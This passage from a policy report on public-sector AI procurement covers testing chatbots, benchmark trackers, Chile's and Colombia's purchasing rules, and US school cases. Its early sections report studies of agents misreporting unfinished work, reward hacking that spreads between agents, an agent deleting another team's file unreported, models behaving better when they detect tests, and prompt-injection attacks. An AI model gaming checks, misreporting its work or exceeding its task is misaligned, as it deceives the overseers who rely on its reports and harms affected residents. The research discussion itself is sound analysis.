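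Caseworkers can greatly reduce that number if they know when the danger arises. If one enquiry in 1,000 concerns someone in hiding, and the chatbot can disclose an address only in those enquiries, it has to fail in fewer than one in ten of them to keep the overall rate below one in 10,000. Twenty-nine clean answers to varied questions of that kind are enough to show this. The county can also remove the danger by not connecting the chatbot to case files, and an IT department can check that it isn't connected. Neither approach deals with dangers that nobody at the county has thought of, and specialists are more useful for those.

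Specialists matter most for agents, systems that take actions in other software as well as answering questions. Suppose the county lets its chatbot update records and close cases. A caseworker can still check whether the agent did the work in 150 cases it marked as complete. This check is worth doing. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent. One had deleted a test it could not convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. Benefits work is different from programming, but an agent could report an unfinished task as finished in either.

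Checking closed cases doesn't reveal what else the agent did along the way, such as opening files it had no reason to read. Someone has to examine its logs to find that out. Testing an agent under pressure can also be dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has some of the most experienced testers in any government, paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the stricter internet controls and live monitoring the institute added before resuming the tests. A county should not attempt tests like these on a system connected to its own records.

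Systems of several agents are harder still to test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent copied it. A vendor that tests each agent separately could therefore report good results for a product that behaves badly as a whole.

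### What published comparisons can tell a buyer

A county can also look up tests that others have run on the model inside its chatbot. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, covers 17 kinds of test. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the check on a task while defeating its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes this test as 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

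Across 20 models, the share of runs in which agents cheated ranged from 0.8 per cent (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) to 62.8 per cent (Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash). That difference is large enough to give a county buying an agent good reason to ask which model it runs on and to be wary of the models that cheated most. Smaller differences are weaker evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, but its plausible range is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent because the testers used only 25 scenarios, which is a small number however often they repeat them. This result alone is not enough reason for a county to choose it over Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs.

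The ranking of models also depends on which property is tested. Some of Google's newer models did best against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the system reads, such as a document that a resident uploads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, puts the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds at 2.3 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Kimi and Nemotron are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A government that hosts such a model itself, perhaps to keep residents' data in the country, may need to add defences that a vendor would otherwise supply.

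Buyers should check how many attempts lie behind any such figure. If a system resists 98 per cent of single attacks and the attacks are independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 26 per cent of the time. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds that developers count in incompatible ways. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while a Google report counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A vendor that reports "0 per cent" without the number of trials gives the county almost no information.

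Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It pays for the public tests itself, keeps its questions private and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It is also developing tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model still came last on prompt injection.

The bigger problem for the county is that these tests run a model in somebody else's scenarios, without the vendor's instructions, documents and filters. Instructions can make a model safer, but only to a limited extent. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that strict warnings reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but increased it in four models. These cheating scores hardly matter for a chatbot that only answers questions. The county can use good published scores to decide what to shortlist and bad ones to decide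 what to ask the vendor, but neither shows how often the product will get the county's own benefit rules wrong.

### Limits that experts face too

Models increasingly recognise tests, and some behave differently when they do. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong blogger peralice (2026) reports a quick experiment using a single scenario. Adding one line that told the model it was in a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour reduced cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent. Cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, falling from 57 to 53 per cent. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, warns policymakers that models may look safer or less capable in tests than they are.

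Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved or worsened its results considerably, depending on whether the explanation was correct. So a buyer can't assume that real behaviour is worse than the published score. Developers don't always provide enough information to judge the difference. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic found signs of test awareness affecting its Mythos 5.2 model's choices in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, but offered little estimate of how this changed the model's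 behaviour.

A county's accuracy tests can be harder to detect than those run by expert laboratories. Laboratories have to invent scenarios that could lead a model to misbehave, and these often look artificial. The county's test questions are real enquiries, so if staff enter them through the public website, little distinguishes them from ordinary use, either to the vendor or in the model's input.

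Test results also go out of date. The blogger peralice reported that models' cheating did not depend on whether they were told about a test, but Fable 5.2 contradicted that finding four days later. Gray Swan's tracker lists five models from OpenAI and Google dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. A county should therefore record the model version with every result and not assume that a result for an earlier version still applies.

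Experts have no agreed test either, as the NIST officials told GAO. Kouremetis found that 37.1 per cent of the models' successes under ordinary instructions involved cheating, while an earlier study put the figure at 3.4 per cent. Royall (2025) contrasts AI with water treatment chemicals and emergency equipment, which cities can buy using clear standards and independent laboratory tests.

### How far AI tools can help

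AI can take over some of the labour by turning a caseworker's notes into test questions, translating them, submitting them to the chatbot and comparing the replies with the answer key. Comparing replies with a key is much easier than judging them without one. If a question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a person qualifies, the county can score the replies with a spreadsheet instead of AI.

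The evidence on AI graders comes mostly from specialists looking for cheating, which is harder to recognise than a wrong income limit. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes an AI monitor that read the full record of what each model did. Its researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, checked it against examples they had found by hand, and still treat its counts as a minimum. When asked, the models often failed to admit cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, considers human inspection and AI judges unreliable, and plants loopholes in tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one.

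A person is not always a better judge than an AI grader, though. When peralice skimmed the runs that an AI grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misstated the numbers in its own code. A confident, well-written answer about housing grants could mislead a busy caseworker in the same way, which is a good reason to write the answer key before reading the model's answers.

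The county can check its AI grader's accuracy by having caseworkers mark a random sample of the same answers. Even a grader that catches four out of five errors weakens the test, because a chatbot exactly at the 2 per cent limit would then pass the 390 questions about 13 per cent of the time instead of 5. The county should also avoid a grader built on the same model as the chatbot, since the two may make the same mistakes. It should not paste residents' details into a tool it has not approved.

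Ready-made tools for testing an AI's conduct still require expertise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used Petri, a free program for auditing models through simulated conversations, to examine whether four models would sabotage safety research. The researchers had to customize it to make the situations realistic, and also checked whether the models could tell the test from real use. A county employee could probably install such a program with an AI assistant's help and get a report the same day. But the county would still need someone who has done this before to judge whether the simulated situations resemble its own and whether a clean report means anything.

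## Case reports from Chile, Colombia and two US school purchases

A case report follows a purchase from its written requirements to what happened afterwards. It is most useful when it covers what the buyer required in writing, who drafted the requirements, what anyone checked before the buyer paid, who found any fault, and what the contract then let the buyer do.

Published cases are unrepresentative because governments and their partners write about projects they are proud of, while journalists and regulators investigate the ones that fail. An ordinary chatbot that works tolerably well gets little attention. Chile's standard terms for buying AI are a showpiece, while the purchases of a chatbot in Los Angeles and of weapons scanners in many American schools became scandals. Colombia's purchasing agency instead searched its contract register for every AI purchase it could find, which gives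 a better picture of ordinary practice but much less detail about each contract.

### How Chile wrote its standard terms

Chile's terms began with a project on ethical algorithms that GobLab, a public innovation laboratory at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, launched in 2020. According to Índice LATAM's *Ethical Algorithms*, the laboratory's director obtained funding from the innovation arm of the Inter-American Development Bank. ChileCompra, the national purchasing agency, joined the same year. The government's digital division, its transparency council, the science ministry and a start-up accelerator also took part.

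The project was meant to help vendors as well as buyers. According to fAIr LAC's *Chile Compra*, the development bank's page on the project, public tenders for decision-making systems had no ethical requirements, and the project would create market opportunities for technology companies, especially start-ups and small firms. This gave vendors a reason to cooperate, but it could also have made the drafters reluctant to require tests that small firms couldn't afford. There is no sign of that in the published accounts.

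Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in procuring AI* describes two years of work in which the team studied existing standards, consulted officials, AI experts and companies, and tried out its ideas in two real purchases. The National Health Fund wanted a model to help it direct inspections and prevent fraud. The Public Defender's Office wanted a way to measure the quality of the legal services it buys from outside lawyers.

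In the second purchase, the Public Defender's Office already had trouble judging the work of the lawyers it contracted, and using an AI system to judge them would give it another supplier's work to verify. It could check the system by having experienced defenders rate a random sample of case files and comparing their ratings with the system's. The health fund could have its inspectors examine some cases that the model flagged and some that it didn't. Open Contracting Partnership reports what the team learned from the pilots, but not how accurate either system was or whether either agency checked.

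ChileCompra issued the terms as Resolution 60 in December 2022, after the Comptroller General's office approved them. OECD's *Formato tipo de bases administrativas para la adquisición de proyectos de ciencia* says that ChileCompra and the university drafted the terms, which covered projects such as user profiling, fraud detection and predictive models. According to Universidad de los Andes' *Administrative Basis for the Procurement of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects*, they were compulsory while in force and applied from a system's planning to its withdrawal. OECD's *AI in public procurement* lists transparency, privacy, non-discrimination and explainability among the requirements.

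So neither an inexperienced Chilean office nor its vendor had to write the ethical requirements. But Romina Garrido, GobLab's acting director, told Open Contracting Partnership that many potential suppliers, including large ones, did not know the concepts behind the requirements. Her team had to write guides and train companies. This training may have mattered as much as the wording of the requirements, because a vendor that doesn't understand a requirement can still produce a document that appears to meet it, as many of the American FactSheets did.

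### What SUSESO learned from using them

*When Purchasing AI, Chile’s Social Security and Medical Insurance Agency Grapples with*, Kaye's 2024 report for the World Privacy Forum, a research group, gives the fullest account of the terms in use. The agency, SUSESO, is Chile's social security regulator and hears final appeals over medical leave. Most appellants have low incomes and need the payments to live on. About 80 people handled around 200,000 claims in a year, roughly ten each per working day, and about 20,000 more were waiting.

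In 2023, SUSESO signed two AI contracts under the compulsory terms, one for a model to help staff manage and resolve medical leave claims and the other for an audit of a model it already used for claims about work-related mental illness. If the auditor has no stake in the model, the separate audit follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to divide such tasks.

The terms required vendors to evaluate their systems for accuracy, transparency, explainability and bias, and to include the results in the project's deliverables. This is stronger than a general promise of fairness, because a vendor that skips the analysis has failed to deliver something the contract names. But a vendor could still comply by delivering a thorough analysis of a bad model, so the requirement is weaker than an acceptance test with a pass mark. Kaye doesn't report any pass mark, or whether SUSESO could withhold payment over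 a poor result.

GobLab helped SUSESO carry out the evaluations. Its staff attended weekly progress meetings on the medical leave model, where they advised on technical decisions such as which variables to train it on. Both models were scored with two GobLab tools, a transparency sheet and a program for measuring bias. Chile's finance ministry, the Ministerio de Hacienda, says the tools are intended for vendors as well as public bodies.

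SUSESO also used two common measures of bias. Suppose a model approves a share a of one group's claims and a share b of another's. The statistical parity difference is

a − b

and the disparate impact ratio is

a / b

If the model approves 60 per cent of women's claims and 75 per cent of men's, the difference is −15 percentage points and the ratio is 0.8. Equal approval rates would give a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1.

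Neither measure shows whether the decisions are right. If women and men have equally strong claims and the model wrongly rejects one valid claim in five from each group, it scores perfectly on both. A gap can also arise without bias, for example if the two groups tend to claim for different illnesses. SUSESO therefore also needs to compare the model's decisions with those of experienced medical staff. The terms covered accuracy, but Kaye gives no scores for accuracy or bias, so outsiders can't tell how good the models were.

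The evaluations count as verification to some extent, because the vendor did not control all the evidence. But few small offices have a university laboratory at their weekly meetings. GobLab was also partly judging a model it had helped to shape, so it might have found it harder than a complete outsider would to notice a flaw in a choice it had recommended.

### How price worked against the other requirements

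Rodrigo Moya, who ran the two projects at SUSESO, told Kaye that the terms were "rigid" and gave more weight to price and competition than to responsible AI. He would have preferred to give more credit to vendors with experience in complex AI projects, data protection, reducing bias and making models explainable.

A made-up example shows how a careful vendor can lose even when a tender has a section on ethics. Suppose price is worth 40 points out of 100 and responsible AI is worth 10. The cheapest bidder gets all 40 points for price, and every other bidder gets 40 multiplied by the lowest price and divided by its own. A careful vendor whose testing makes its bid 25 per cent higher than the cheapest gets 32 points, 8 fewer. If the bids are otherwise equal, it must score more than 8 points higher on responsible AI to win. An official who can't judge the two bidders' answers will probably give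 them similar marks, and the cheaper bid will win.

Giving the ethics section more weight would help only if the official could tell good answers from bad ones. It would also have drawbacks, because marks for experience favour established firms over the start-ups the project was supposed to help, and the Italian roadworks data suggest that scoring several criteria raises the risk of corruption.

A buyer could instead make safety a minimum that every bidder must meet and then choose on price. This suits a ready-made chatbot, which the buyer can test before awarding the contract. SUSESO was buying a model that did not exist yet, so it could compare only promises and past work. A buyer in that position has to rely more on an acceptance test at the end, or first pay two vendors for small trial versions, as the Pentagon did with Maven.

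Moya still thought the terms had worked in one respect, because they made vendors analyse and document the impact of their systems. Within SUSESO, colleagues in other units, such as finance, also took bias and transparency more seriously because they were formal requirements. Moya admitted that he too had needed the push to spend time on ethical questions while under pressure from deadlines and budgets. Like the American city reviewer whose council policy let her reject a product, he benefited from having a rule to cite, which gives an official much more support than voluntary guidance does.

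Moya also noticed that the terms did not say how staff and the model should share the work of deciding claims. He wanted the models to support human decisions, not replace them, and worried that a good result on a bias test would strengthen the case for letting the model decide alone. With 200,000 claims a year, a model that was wrong 2 per cent of the time would make 4,000 wrong decisions, even if the errors were spread evenly across groups.

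An office can put that limit into a contract without any technical knowledge. It could require that the system never reject a claim unless a named member of staff approves. An IT department can check that the software enforces this. Checking that the staff member really considers each claim is harder, especially at ten claims a day, but the office could include some deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many its staff correct.

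Kaye reports no fault in either model. The medical leave model was still in development when she wrote, and SUSESO expected to start using it within months. Her account is good evidence of how the terms affected the purchase, but it can't show whether claimants were better off.

### Why the terms lasted only a year

ChileCompra revoked the AI terms in December 2023, along with other standard bidding documents. The published reason was to adapt them to a new purchasing law, rather than any failure of the terms or successful opposition from vendors. The reform consists of Law 21,634 and new regulations, Decree 661 of 2024. Legalease's *Legal Landscapes* (2026) calls it the most profound change to Chilean procurement in two decades.

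Any office that relies on centrally written model clauses risks losing them if nobody maintains them. Chile's lapsed because of a reform that was not about AI. A capable office could have kept a copy and adapted the terms itself, but one with no lawyer or technical specialist to spare would more likely have gone back to an ordinary software contract.

In the same month, ChileCompra published voluntary guidance that anyone could use. According to the Open Contracting Partnership, it lists questions to ask at each stage of a purchase, recommends checking the availability and quality of data, and lets buyers choose clauses to suit the project. This flexibility addresses Moya's complaint about rigidity.

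ChileCompra updated the guidance on 12 March 2026 as Directive 44. OECD's *Public Procurement Directive No. 44/2026 for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2026) describes it as non-binding. The directive applies to every purchasing method, with most emphasis on projects that involve personal data, complex technology or automated decisions. It recommends a team with several kinds of expertise, and ethical, legal and technical assessments before the tender. It also proposes contract clauses on algorithmic audits, data protection assessments and security, and recommends that people be able to understand decisions made with AI.

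Most of the subjects in the 2022 terms therefore remain, but addressing them is no longer mandatory. That probably suits experienced offices, which can drop what doesn't apply to them. Inexperienced offices are less likely to know which clauses they need, so a fixed rule, like the Russian preference for domestic goods, would probably help them more.

The guidance can still strongly affect a purchase once an office uses it. Legalease notes that Chilean law requires strict adherence to the bidding terms, so an office that puts an audit right into its tender should be well placed to insist on it.

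### The missing results

None of these accounts of the Chilean terms includes a measured effect on the systems agencies bought. They give no error rate, no count of contracts that used the terms, and no example of an agency refusing a system because of an evaluation's findings. The OECD's entry on Directive 44 lists mainly "expected" results, including more audits and better tender documents. That is fair for a document a few months old, but the original terms date from 2022. The OECD's page on those terms lists no use cases, although it relies on users to submit them and SUSESO clearly did use the terms.

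Chile's purchasing records could show whether making the terms compulsory changed what offices required. The terms were compulsory for about a year, and the obligation ended for a reason unrelated to AI. Researchers could count how many AI tenders on the national purchasing platform from 2022 to 2025 required an evaluation of bias or accuracy. If such requirements became common in 2023 and rare again in 2024, the obligation probably caused the change. If they remained common, offices may have learned to include them. Checking how many vendors delivered the evaluations would show whether anybody enforced the requirements.

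Residents can't easily find faults on the government's behalf. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (June 2026) reported on a study by Chile's transparency council, which had taken part in the GobLab project. The council sent formal information requests to 18 public bodies that seemed to use automated systems for benefits, subsidies or services. It found gaps in what people could learn about these systems, which can affect medical leave, pensions, school admissions and where people vote. The council had published guidance on algorithmic transparency in 2023, after a survey of more than 800 public bodies and a trial with seven algorithms in four of them.

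National law may not replace the lost obligation soon. In September 2026 the government was preparing to change an AI bill that had been in Congress since 2023. *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (Corvalán, 2026) reports that the government wanted a more flexible approach than the bill's original preventive, European-style one. Experts warned that the government would have to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected. Until a law settles the matter, safety requirements in Chilean purchases depend largely on what each buyer chooses to put in its tender.

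Some AI may also reach Chilean offices without a tender. In November 2026 the science ministry made an agreement with OpenAI, under which the company will train public officials in AI for free. Olmos (2026), in *Expertos valoran acuerdo del Ministerio de Ciencia con OpenAI*, reports that the government calls it a non-binding framework for exploring cooperation, and that experts welcomed it but worried about sensitive state data. The training could help officials who have never used a language model, but they may then learn what to expect of AI from a company that could later sell it to them. Directive 44 is guidance on purchases, so it probably has little bearing on an agreement in which the state buys nothing.

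### What Colombia found in its contract register

Colombia must include AI clauses in contracts but has no standard purchasing terms like those Chile had in 2023. Its purchasing agency, Colombia Compra Eficiente, studied public purchasing of AI before writing legal guidance. Bonilla Prieto, Saavedra Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnóstico sobre la contratación pública de soluciones tecnológicas que incorporan inteligencia artificial*, searched the national contract register for keywords such as "machine learning" and "chatbot".

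The Colombian diagnosis found 54 contracts directly for AI between 2020 and 2025, an average of nine a year for the whole country. Together they were worth 67 billion pesos, or about $16 million at 4,100 pesos to the dollar. The true number of contracts is almost certainly higher, because keyword searches miss some and, according to the diagnosis, only about 40 per cent of public procurement by value goes through electronic platforms. Even if the search missed four contracts out of five, most Colombian offices would seldom buy AI, and few could learn from their own repeated purchases.

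Some of the agency's conclusions are uncertain because the numbers are small. Years with many small contracts alternate with years with a few large ones, which Bonilla Prieto and colleagues interpret as a deliberate strategy. There were seven contracts in 2025 and four in 2023, so one or two big projects could produce the same pattern by chance.

Agencies spent 47.8 per cent of the money on 11 contracts that they awarded directly, without a competition. These averaged about 2.9 billion pesos each, compared with 0.8 billion for the other 43. Another 25 per cent went through special regimes, which have their own purchasing rules. Agencies made no significant use of open tendering, the normal method under Colombian law. Bonilla Prieto and colleagues suggest that few suppliers are qualified for such specialised work, and that agencies lack guidance on how to run a competition for AI.

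A Colombian office that makes a direct award negotiates with one vendor, so it can't compare several products on the same test questions or use other bids to judge what error rate or price is reasonable. It can still require an acceptance test, and the lack of comparison gives it more reason to. A direct award doesn't have to lead to a bad system, and Carril and colleagues' model favoured not advertising the most complex purchases.

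The clearest sign of a lack of expertise in Colombia is that less than 1 per cent of the AI money went through open merit contests, which the country uses to hire consultants and other experts. To run one, an office needs precise technical criteria and staff who know enough about AI to apply them. Bonilla Prieto and colleagues conclude that public bodies apparently lack these.

Colombian agencies spend heavily on outside contractors. The diagnosis counts 1,130 service contracts connected with AI, worth 764 billion pesos, about eleven times the value of the 54 contracts for AI itself. The contractors design models, connect systems, manage projects over their lifetimes and draft requirements. So in many cases a contractor probably writes the specification. Bonilla Prieto and colleagues argue that the state is outsourcing its knowledge of technology when it should be building its own.

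That may be too pessimistic about some of these contracts. A data scientist on a two-year service contract who works in the ministry and reports to its managers could protect its interests better than a consulting firm. As with any consultant, much depends on whether the ministry's own staff can run the tests after the contract ends, which the diagnosis doesn't report.

Local governments spend much less on AI than national ones. Bodies in Bogotá accounted for 79 per cent of the value of AI contracts, and those in Antioquia, the region around Medellín, for another 15 per cent. In 2025, national bodies signed contracts worth 19 billion pesos and local ones signed contracts worth less than 0.7 billion. Local bodies made more use of a method in which the buyer invites offers before awarding directly. Bonilla Prieto and colleagues first interpret this as a simpler method for offices with limited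 capacity and later as a commitment to openness and competition, and the figures fit either explanation.

### A duty without a template

Colombian agencies also have a legal duty that Chilean ones no longer have. In September 2025, Colombia's inspector general and ombudsman issued a joint directive after a Constitutional Court ruling on access to information about algorithms. Bonilla Prieto and colleagues explain that the directive requires public bodies to include clauses on transparency and good development practice in every contract for an algorithmic system. Agencies had until about the end of March 2026 to comply.

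The directive also requires public bodies to publish basic facts about each system, such as its purpose, its developer and the kind of data it uses. For high-risk systems, including those that allocate benefits, they must also publish the criteria for decisions, an analysis of the system's impact, the steps taken to reduce risks and a way for people to object. An annual survey will check compliance.

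Colombia therefore requires its offices to include AI clauses but, according to the diagnosis, gives them too little help structuring the purchase. Chile gives its offices detailed help but no longer requires them to use it. During 2023 Chile both provided the help and required its use, so SUSESO's experience deserves more attention than two contracts otherwise would.

Even the Colombian duty mainly requires disclosure. Publication would help residents or journalists ask questions, but somebody would still have to test a system to find its error rate.

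Bonilla Prieto and colleagues want the coming guidance to explain when a direct award is legal and to cover technical requirements, criteria for scoring bids, and clauses on risk, knowledge transfer, supervision and audits. Their diagnosis covers the legal form, value and location of contracts, but doesn't report any acceptance tests, error rates, discovered faults or cancelled contracts. More than half the money, 38 billion pesos, was in contracts that the register classified as "other", so the type of agreement is often unclear.

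Chile is a high-income country and Colombia an upper-middle-income one, and both have national purchasing agencies and searchable records. Their experience may not apply to a low-income country whose ministries buy AI with a donor's money or under a foreign supplier's standard terms. A full account of one such contract, including its requirements and test results, would be more useful evidence than another description of Chile's terms.

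### A chatbot whose vendor collapsed

The Los Angeles school district is far larger and richer than the typical inexperienced buyer, but its best-known AI purchase failed in a way that could also happen to a small buyer. In 2023 the district agreed to pay a start-up called AllHere up to $6 million over five years for "Ed", a chatbot to help students and their parents track school work, grades and attendance. The district launched Ed to its first users in March 2024. About three months later AllHere ran out of money and furloughed most of its staff. The district, which had already paid about $3 million, switched the chatbot off.

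The district had written rules on how vendors could handle students' data. A former AllHere engineer told the district's inspector general and journalists that the chatbot broke these rules by unnecessarily including students' personal information in requests to outside companies. If he was right, the district had adequately specified this safety property but had not adequately verified it. A technically trained person could have looked for the problem by entering invented student records and examining what the chatbot sent out, but a teacher who tried the chatbot would have seen nothing wrong.

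The timing of the payments also mattered. If the district had paid in equal yearly instalments, it would have spent $1.2 million in the first year instead of $3 million. Paying early can make sense because a start-up needs money to build its product, but the buyer then carries the risk that the start-up fails. The buyer can limit the loss by paying for each stage only after a test, and by having a third party hold a copy of the software that the buyer may use if the vendor closes.

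A penalty clause would have been worth little against AllHere, because the company went bankrupt. In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged the company's founder with defrauding investors. They alleged that she had claimed revenue of $3.7 million for 2020 when the true figure was about $11,000, and had falsely named large school systems as customers. The allegations concern what she told investors, not the district. Still, they suggest that calling a vendor's listed customers before signing is a simple precaution for any buyer.

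### Weapons scanners and a regulator's help

Schools that bought scanners from Evolv could test the physical product without any knowledge of AI. The scanners use sensors and software to look for weapons as people walk through, and are supposed to ignore phones, keys and other harmless items. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused the company of making false claims about how well the scanners did this. By then hundreds of American schools were using them.

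According to the FTC's complaint, a student took a seven-inch knife past the scanners at one school in October 2022 and stabbed another student. Staff then made the scanners more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 per cent. In a school with 1,000 students, that would mean about 500 unnecessary searches every morning.

A scanner set to detect more weapons also raises more false alarms, so a school has to specify both detection and false alarm rates at the same setting. Otherwise, a vendor could meet a promise to detect knives by making the alarm sound for almost everyone, or a promise of short queues by letting the scanner miss more weapons. A better requirement would list the weapons that matter to the school and set separate limits on missed weapons and false alarms.

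The school could verify the requirement over a few days without a data scientist. If staff carried knives through 59 times and the scanner caught every one, they could be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 5 per cent. They would have to vary the knives, the bags and the positions. They could also count the false alarms on an ordinary morning. The school should run the knife test with the police or a security adviser when no students are in the building.

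The FTC's case was about Evolv's advertising, so it does not establish what each school's contract said. But the settlement shows how hard it can be for a buyer to leave a contract. Schools typically had contracts lasting several years. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let schools cancel if they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Even the last of these schools had been bound by its contract for well over a year before the settlement. An acceptance test in the original contract could have let a school cancel before it had paid.

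In both American cases, the warnings that became public came from outside the purchasing process. A former employee complained about Ed, and a stabbing exposed the weakness of the scanners. This fits the prediction that offices which don't test products will learn about serious failures from other people. But the support is weak, because cases like these become well known when outsiders uncover them. An office that finds a product unsafe in an acceptance test and sends it back has little reason to publicise it, so the purchases in which verification worked best may be the least likely to be reported.

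## Whether outside bodies can supply the missing expertise

The Federal Trade Commission helped the schools that had bought Evolv's scanners, but only after they had signed long contracts. An intermediary is more useful before the buyer signs. It can draft contract terms, pre-select vendors, test systems, certify companies or products, or advise on a single purchase. The interests of whoever pays for this work can influence what the intermediary looks for.

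### Templates and shared experience

The GovAI Coalition, which publishes the AI FactSheet, mostly drafts documents for its members to reuse. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, the city started it in 2023 because vendors hesitated to explain how their products used data, and staff in other agencies had the same problem. About 50 agencies joined the first meeting. Kuehnert and colleagues counted more than 600 public bodies and over 50 vendors, and GovTech's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit* reported more than 900 member agencies in April 2026. This growth is a sign of demand, though an agency can join without using any of the documents.

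The GovAI Coalition's first toolkit (2024) included a vendor agreement, an AI policy, an incident response plan and a vendor registry. A city can copy these documents, which saves it most of the drafting work. The coalition also gives small buyers some bargaining power, because in practice a vendor must complete a FactSheet to join or to sell to member agencies. But its reviewers mainly check that the form is complete and don't check that the answers are accurate, so a vendor can meet the condition with vague answers like those on many of the forms.

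The templates also require some expertise. The GovAI Coalition tells an agency to pass the policy manual to "your AI expert" and the incident plan to its cybersecurity expert. If an agency has no AI expert, its staff can follow a short guide to becoming one, which starts with an introduction from *Wired* magazine and a series of explanatory videos. These materials are a sensible start for a caseworker, but they won't teach anyone to judge a security test. San José also warns that the templates are not legal advice, so each buyer still needs a lawyer.

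Government employees who volunteer their time do much of the coalition's work. They have nothing to sell, but their main jobs come first, and templates for fast-changing products need regular revision. The Packard Foundation's *City of San Jose* records a $150,000 grant for the coalition, perhaps enough to employ one experienced specialist for a year. San José Spotlight reported that other foundations were reluctant to contribute while the coalition remained a government body. San José's council then voted to turn it into an independent nonprofit with a board of government officials. That should make it easier to hire staff, but the coalition will have to be careful about taking money from AI companies.

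The evidence of the GovAI Coalition's effect is mostly counts of its members' activity. The coalition reports that by August 2025 members had submitted more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts and shared more than 50 examples of AI use. Nobody seems to have compared members' contracts, or the error rates of the systems they bought, with those of similar agencies outside the coalition.

San Antonio's experience suggests that good wording alone does not make requirements effective. Royall reports that her team there put requirements based on its own pilots into the city's purchases but lacked the market power to make them work. She wants cities to put tested performance standards into joint contracts, so that a vendor that meets them can sell to many cities at once. The coalition's procurement committee has begun looking for suitable products.

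Sharing tests could save even more work than sharing clauses. Suppose twenty counties apply the same state benefit rules. The largest of the chatbot tests described earlier, with 970 questions, would take one county about 400 hours, but only about 20 hours each if the twenty divided the work. Each could spend another 20 hours on 50 questions about its own local rules. However, twenty counties are more likely to leak the questions than one, and a coalition that includes vendors would have to keep the questions from those vendors.

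### Central buyers

Central purchasing offices can do the testing themselves. GSA launched USAi, its platform of AI models for federal agencies, in August 2025. FedTech (2025) describes a console where agencies can compare models for performance, safety and suitability, and create their own tests. GSA officials told GAO that they test models before awarding multi-year contracts and run their own repeated tests, partly to find out whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

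In March 2026, GSA announced that NIST's AI testing centre would help it choose and interpret tests, and that the two would write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. An agency that has never tested a model can therefore benefit from the specialists' expertise without working with them directly.

In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026), GSA's Ryan Palmer says USAi handles the "boring" work of acquisition and testing, so that agencies can "just rapidly turn the key". This avoids a lot of duplication, but it could lead an agency to skip testing a model on its own work. GSA's general tests cannot show how well a model applies the rules on veterans' disability claims. An agency can test that in the USAi console, but someone at the agency has to write the questions.

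Agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of use for USAi, a change Will (2026) reported in September in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. GSA therefore has a financial reason to attract agencies and to avoid discouraging them with bad test results. This incentive is weaker than it would be for a company selling one model, because an agency that rejects one model on USAi can switch to another and still pay GSA's fee.

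Central buying has its clearest effect on price, as it did for Italy's purchasing agency. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reports a 40 per cent discount on use of Claude models, with no minimum purchase. No similar figure exists for how many errors central buying prevents. Counties can buy from GSA's catalogue but are not among USAi's customers.

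Other governments have concentrated on pre-selecting vendors. Canada's federal government set up a list of qualified AI suppliers in 2019, with stricter entry conditions for larger contracts, and Britain's central purchasing body opened a list to the whole public sector in 2020. A list can steer a small office away from firms with no relevant experience. But it screens companies rather than their products, so an experienced company can still sell a chatbot that gets the local housing rules wrong.

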